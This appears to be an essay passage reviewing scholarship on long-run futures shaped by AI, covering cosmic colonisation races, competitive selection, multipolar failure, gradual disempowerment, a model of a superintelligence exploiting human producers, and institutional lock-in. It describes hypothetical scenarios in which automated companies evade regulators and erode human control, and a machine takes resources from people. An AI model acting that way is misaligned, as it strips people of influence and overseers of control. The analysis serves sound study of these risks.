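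Several things could weaken this selection, including longer trips between colonies. Hanson's colonists make short hops, so there are many generations in which the fastest can pull ahead. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe quickly, points out that long-range settlement involves few generations, so internal competition might lead to different strategies. If one group sets aside 1% of its resources for good lives and therefore founds 99% as many colonies per generation as its rivals, it will have 90% as many colonies as they do after ten generations, but 0.004% as many after a thousand.

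Colonists might also postpone creating good lives until the race is over. A group could race as hard as any other, then build its cities with the sunlight and heavy materials that racers can't use quickly. Selection at the frontier would not remove this group, because during the race it would behave just like a group that cared only about speed. It would lose little by waiting, since stars shine for billions of years. On this view, competition would favour patient groups but would not particularly select against those that value happiness.

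But this reply assumes settlers can keep the stars they reach. If raiders can take those stars, the settlers have to keep arming themselves and may never have time to enjoy their cities. So the reply depends on whether defence is easier than attack over interstellar distances, which nobody knows.

Property rights would also slow the race, but somebody would have to enforce them. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, an email to Wei Dai, Hanson (1998) argued that the cost of catching colonists who exceeded the permitted speed would rise roughly exponentially with their head start. Dai suggested that the pressure would affect only the borders between competing regions, which might leave the interiors mostly untouched. Hanson doubted that this would last long, though he thought it would take a model to be sure.

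Ten years later, Hanson (2008) wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. His forecast therefore describes what happens if they don't coordinate strongly. We can't learn much about whether he is right from the sky, because it would look just as empty if no wave of fast colonists ever started as it would if one had passed Earth and left the slow-burning resources behind, which Hanson suggested might have happened.

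### What competition might remove

Bostrom worried more about whether anyone would be left to enjoy anything than about wasted stars. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he described two ways unchecked competition could eliminate what people value while technology kept advancing.

In one scenario, people copy their minds into computers and then replace their mental skills, one at a time, with specialised programs that work better. Each replacement makes them more productive. Eventually the economy consists of very efficient programs trading with each other, and nobody is conscious.

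In the other scenario, conscious beings survive but have no fun. Bostrom suggested that humour, art, dancing and other playful activities may have spread partly because they show off qualities that are hard to fake. If minds could inspect one another's abilities directly, showing off would no longer be worth the effort. Those who worked all the time would then grow faster than those who didn't.

Suppose two groups start with equal wealth. The first reinvests everything and grows by 5% a year, while the second spends a little on music and friends and grows by 4%. After 100 years the second group owns 28% of the total, and after 500 years it owns 0.8%.

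The musicians would still be over 300 million times richer than at the start, if growth could continue for that long. Their small share matters only if both groups need something that doesn't grow, such as land or starlight, or if the workers use their wealth to take what the musicians have. The musicians could also keep pace by saving now and playing later, as the patient colonists would.

Bostrom thought a singleton could prevent both outcomes by changing incentives. In the example, a tax that lowered the workers' growth from 5% to 4% would keep the two shares equal. But if one country refused to collect the tax, the workers could move there and grow as before, which is why Bostrom wanted a single authority at the top.

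### Companies that nobody steers

Andrew Critch, who had studied how one machine might serve several owners, expected trouble much sooner. In 2021 he published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which tells its central story three times, varying which jobs the machines take over first.

In one version, companies buy software that can run a business better than its managers. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all of them do. The most automated companies start to trade mainly with each other, in digital currencies that regulators can't follow. Their products are so cheap that nobody can show in court that consumers are harmed. By the time people realise that these companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people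 need and machines don't.

In another version the software replaces engineers before managers, but the outcome is the same. Critch compared this to a group walking to a restaurant: if one walker wanders off, the others keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front. Making one company's AI safer might achieve as little as distracting one walker. He therefore wanted people to reduce the competitive pressure as well as make each machine more faithful to its owner.

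Critics replied that the machines in the story don't do what their owners want. A machine that did could compete as hard as any other and still spend the proceeds on its shareholders, including on keeping their air breathable. It would also warn the board about what was happening. Keeping people alive would take only a small share of such a rich economy's output.

Critch answered that faithfulness comes in degrees and that boards would trade some of it for speed. A board that meets its automated chief executive every week may lose business to one that meets it once a year, so the first board cancels the meetings, even though it would prefer that every board kept them. If each of 10,000 successive decisions preserved 99.99% of the machine's faithfulness to its owner, only 37% would remain. But this calculation assumes that errors build up, and an occasional meeting might correct them.

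The boards could agree to keep their meetings, but competition law makes companies wary of agreeing to slow down together. A government could instead require the meetings. In one of Critch's versions, governments demand more reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and grow faster, until the stricter countries give in.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the worry from companies to governments and culture. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can fill those roles, people may lose influence even if no machine rebels and nobody plans a coup. The losses would reinforce each other. For example, automated companies could use their wealth to change the law in ways that make them harder to tax.

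Suppose a government collects 80 of its 100 units of revenue from people's wages, so a general strike would ruin it. After automation, it collects 195 units from companies and 5 from wages. It can afford much better hospitals, and may well build them. But a strike would cost it only 2.5% of its revenue, so people would have to rely on its goodwill or on laws it was still willing to obey.

Countries with large oil revenues give some idea of what might follow. Several Gulf monarchies pay for generous public services with oil money and allow their citizens little say in government. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a stable democracy before it found any and remains one. This suggests that people can keep their influence if they protect it while they still have bargaining power. The comparison is imperfect because Norway still needs its citizens to work in its hospitals and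 serve in its army.

Faithful AI advisers might also help people notice the danger and organise against it. This is the best reply to Kulveit and colleagues, as it was to Critch. But good advice helps people less when they have nothing left to withhold, and most people own too few shares to live on the profits of automated companies.

### The benefits of having rivals

Rivalry also allows more than one attempt at a problem. If five laboratories try five independent methods of curing a disease, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one will work is 83%. If all five copy the leader's method, the chance is 30%. Heylighen and Campbell thought competitors usually copy each other, so having many owners doesn't guarantee much variety.

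Rivals can also reverse each other's decisions. When the Ming court ended China's great ocean voyages in the 1430s, no other Chinese ruler could continue them. Columbus, by contrast, found support in Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down. The people of the Americas suffered terribly as a result, so a rival's support for a rejected project can also do harm.

Perhaps the most important benefit of rivalry is that people can leave. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) examines how much this would protect them from a machine that cared nothing for them and that no government could punish. The machine wants zinc, which people produce. Each period it can steal everything, take only part, or pay for the zinc, but it never pays because taking is cheaper. If it steals everything, some people flee permanently to the territory of a rival machine that takes less.

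Let *S* be what the machine gets by stealing everything once, *T* what it gets each period by skimming, and *s* what it gets each period after people have fled. Its patience, *δ*, is what a unit of zinc next period is worth to it now, between 0 and 1. Skimming forever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*), and stealing is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). The machine therefore skims when

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

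The right side is what it gains today by stealing, and the left side is the discounted loss from having fewer people to take from. In the table, *S* is 100 and *T* is 40.

| Case | *δ* | *s* | Value of skimming | Value of stealing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient machine, easy exit | 0.9 | 10 | 400 | 190 | Skims |
| Impatient machine, easy exit | 0.5 | 10 | 80 | 110 | Steals |
| Patient machine, difficult exit | 0.9 | 35 | 400 | 415 | Steals |

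In the last case the machine is as patient as in the first, but it loses little by robbing people because so few of them can leave. A ruler who wants to take more therefore has a reason to close the border, as East Germany did in 1961 after millions of its citizens had gone west. The rivals could also agree to take equally large amounts, much as pricing agents have kept prices high without exchanging messages.

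Thompson finds the same condition for a machine with no rivals. Here *s* is low because people who have lost everything have no reason to produce much. A patient machine would tax people rather than take everything, to keep them working. Restraint therefore doesn't require rivals, but rivals can limit how much the machine takes. If people who produce 100 units could keep 50 by moving to a rival, the local machine must leave them about 50. Without a rival, it might leave them 20, if they would still work for that.

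The result depends on people producing something the machine can't easily replace. If the machine could take their land and run the mines with robots, *s* might be as high as *T*, and no amount of patience would satisfy the condition. Thompson answers that the machine would have better uses for its computing power than mining zinc. But people also use land and energy that the machine might want. Horses could still pull ploughs when they were no longer worth their feed, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

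Even where the condition holds and prevents total theft, life could be very bad. Thompson notes that the same reasoning applies to slavery, since a patient owner would feed and educate slaves and treat their illnesses if that made them produce more.

### How AI could make an institution last

A single authority could end the competition, and AI might let it stay in power far longer than any government has. Political systems change partly because the people who run them die. Stalin died in 1953, and within three years his successor had denounced him. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI could remove many such causes of change. An institution with AI as capable as people could preserve its founders' aims exactly and pursue them for at least millions of years.

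The founders could give their aims to an AI and store copies of it in many places. If an unforeseen question came up, officials could start a fresh copy of the original AI and ask it. They could also compare later versions with the original to see whether the aims had drifted. AI police and soldiers would not retire, desert or lose faith in the cause.

Copies protect against accidental damage very effectively. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance a year of developing an error, independently of the others, and every year the majority corrects the rest. With three copies, the chance that a majority goes wrong in a given year is about one in 3,400. With seven, it is about one in three million. The protection is much weaker if all the copies share a flaw that appears under the same conditions.

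Exact copying also preserves any mistake in the original. Developers can't yet reliably give an AI the aims they intend, so an institution that tried this today might preserve something its founders never wanted. Finnveden and colleagues were describing what AI could make possible if no outside power were strong enough to interfere, not predicting that anyone would do it.

### What permanent unity would end and what it would preserve

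Lasting institutions could enforce rules over very long distances. In Hanson's race, nobody could catch colonists who broke the speed limit, but an AI on every ship could stop them from breaking it if it reliably enforced the same law. The point about long journeys in *Space races* also matters here, because a law that has to survive ten generations of colonies has fewer chances to fail than one that has to survive a thousand. The same institutions could collect Bostrom's tax everywhere.

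A world government could also turn down a weapon without worrying that a neighbour would build it. The shoguns did this for two centuries, and a world government wouldn't have to fear foreign warships as they did. But Japan also missed the early development of the steam engine, and the arrival of those warships made that impossible to ignore. Under a permanent world government, people might never learn what they had missed, because there would be no outsiders to show them.

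Moral mistakes would be worse. If a world authority had permanently fixed the laws of 1750, slavery would still be legal in much of the world. People today may be making mistakes that their descendants would find just as shocking. A bad law with a 50% chance of surviving each century lasts two centuries on average, while one with a 99.9% chance lasts a thousand centuries. A good law would last just as long, so the value of permanence depends on what people make permanent and how sure they can be that they have chosen well.

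One compromise is to fix only a few rules and leave everything else open to change. Germany's constitution does this by forbidding amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. A world authority might similarly prevent anyone from seizing permanent control, without deciding what people should value or which technologies they should use. But whoever interpreted the rules could gradually stretch them.

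### Trade between different values

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse considered this kind of mixed future in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). They doubted that most people would come to agree on what is good, even with plenty of time to think. But people who disagree could still share power and trade, so that each group got most of what it cared about.

Suppose group A mainly wants to protect wild nature near Earth, while group B wants as many happy people as possible and doesn't mind where they live. A values all of nearby space at 80 and all of distant space at 20, while B values them at 10 and 90. If each group gets half of each region, both get a value of 50. If A takes all of nearby space and B takes all of distant space, A gets 80 and B gets 90. Philosophers call this moral trade, because both sides gain from their different ideas of what is good without either changing its mind.

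Even with the trade, the groups' machines would serve different purposes, since A's machines would plant forests and B's would build cities. The trade works best when the groups want different things. If both cared only about nearby space, one could gain only at the other's expense.

Threats could destroy much of the benefit. Suppose group C can, with few resources, create something that B finds horrifying, such as large numbers of suffering minds, and that B would lose 60 points if C did so. B might hand over resources worth 40 points to stop it, which would leave B with 50, no more than before it traded with A. If B refused and C carried out the threat, B would have 30. MacAskill and Moorhouse thought such threats could take away much of the value of an otherwise good future, even if the groups making them carried out only a few.

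Common rules could forbid threats while leaving owners free to bargain, but the two can be hard to tell apart. An owner who refuses to give up nearby space unless a rival pays is engaging in ordinary trade, while one who plans to do something only because the rival would hate it is making a threat. A court would have to judge the second owner's reasons, and that owner would have a strong incentive to invent an innocent one.

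If fewer people held power, there would also be fewer values to trade. Suppose one person in ten holds a moral view that would lead to a much better use of resources. If 1,000 people chosen at random each control a share, some will almost certainly hold that view. If only three people chosen at random control everything, the chance that at least one holds it is 27%. Real owners are not a random sample, and the qualities that help someone gain control of powerful machines may make certain views more or less common among them.

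An authority strong enough to stop C could also rob A and B, and it would have trouble making a credible promise not to. Owners could reduce the risk by dividing control of the enforcement machines and agreeing on the rules early, while each is still strong enough to refuse a bad deal.
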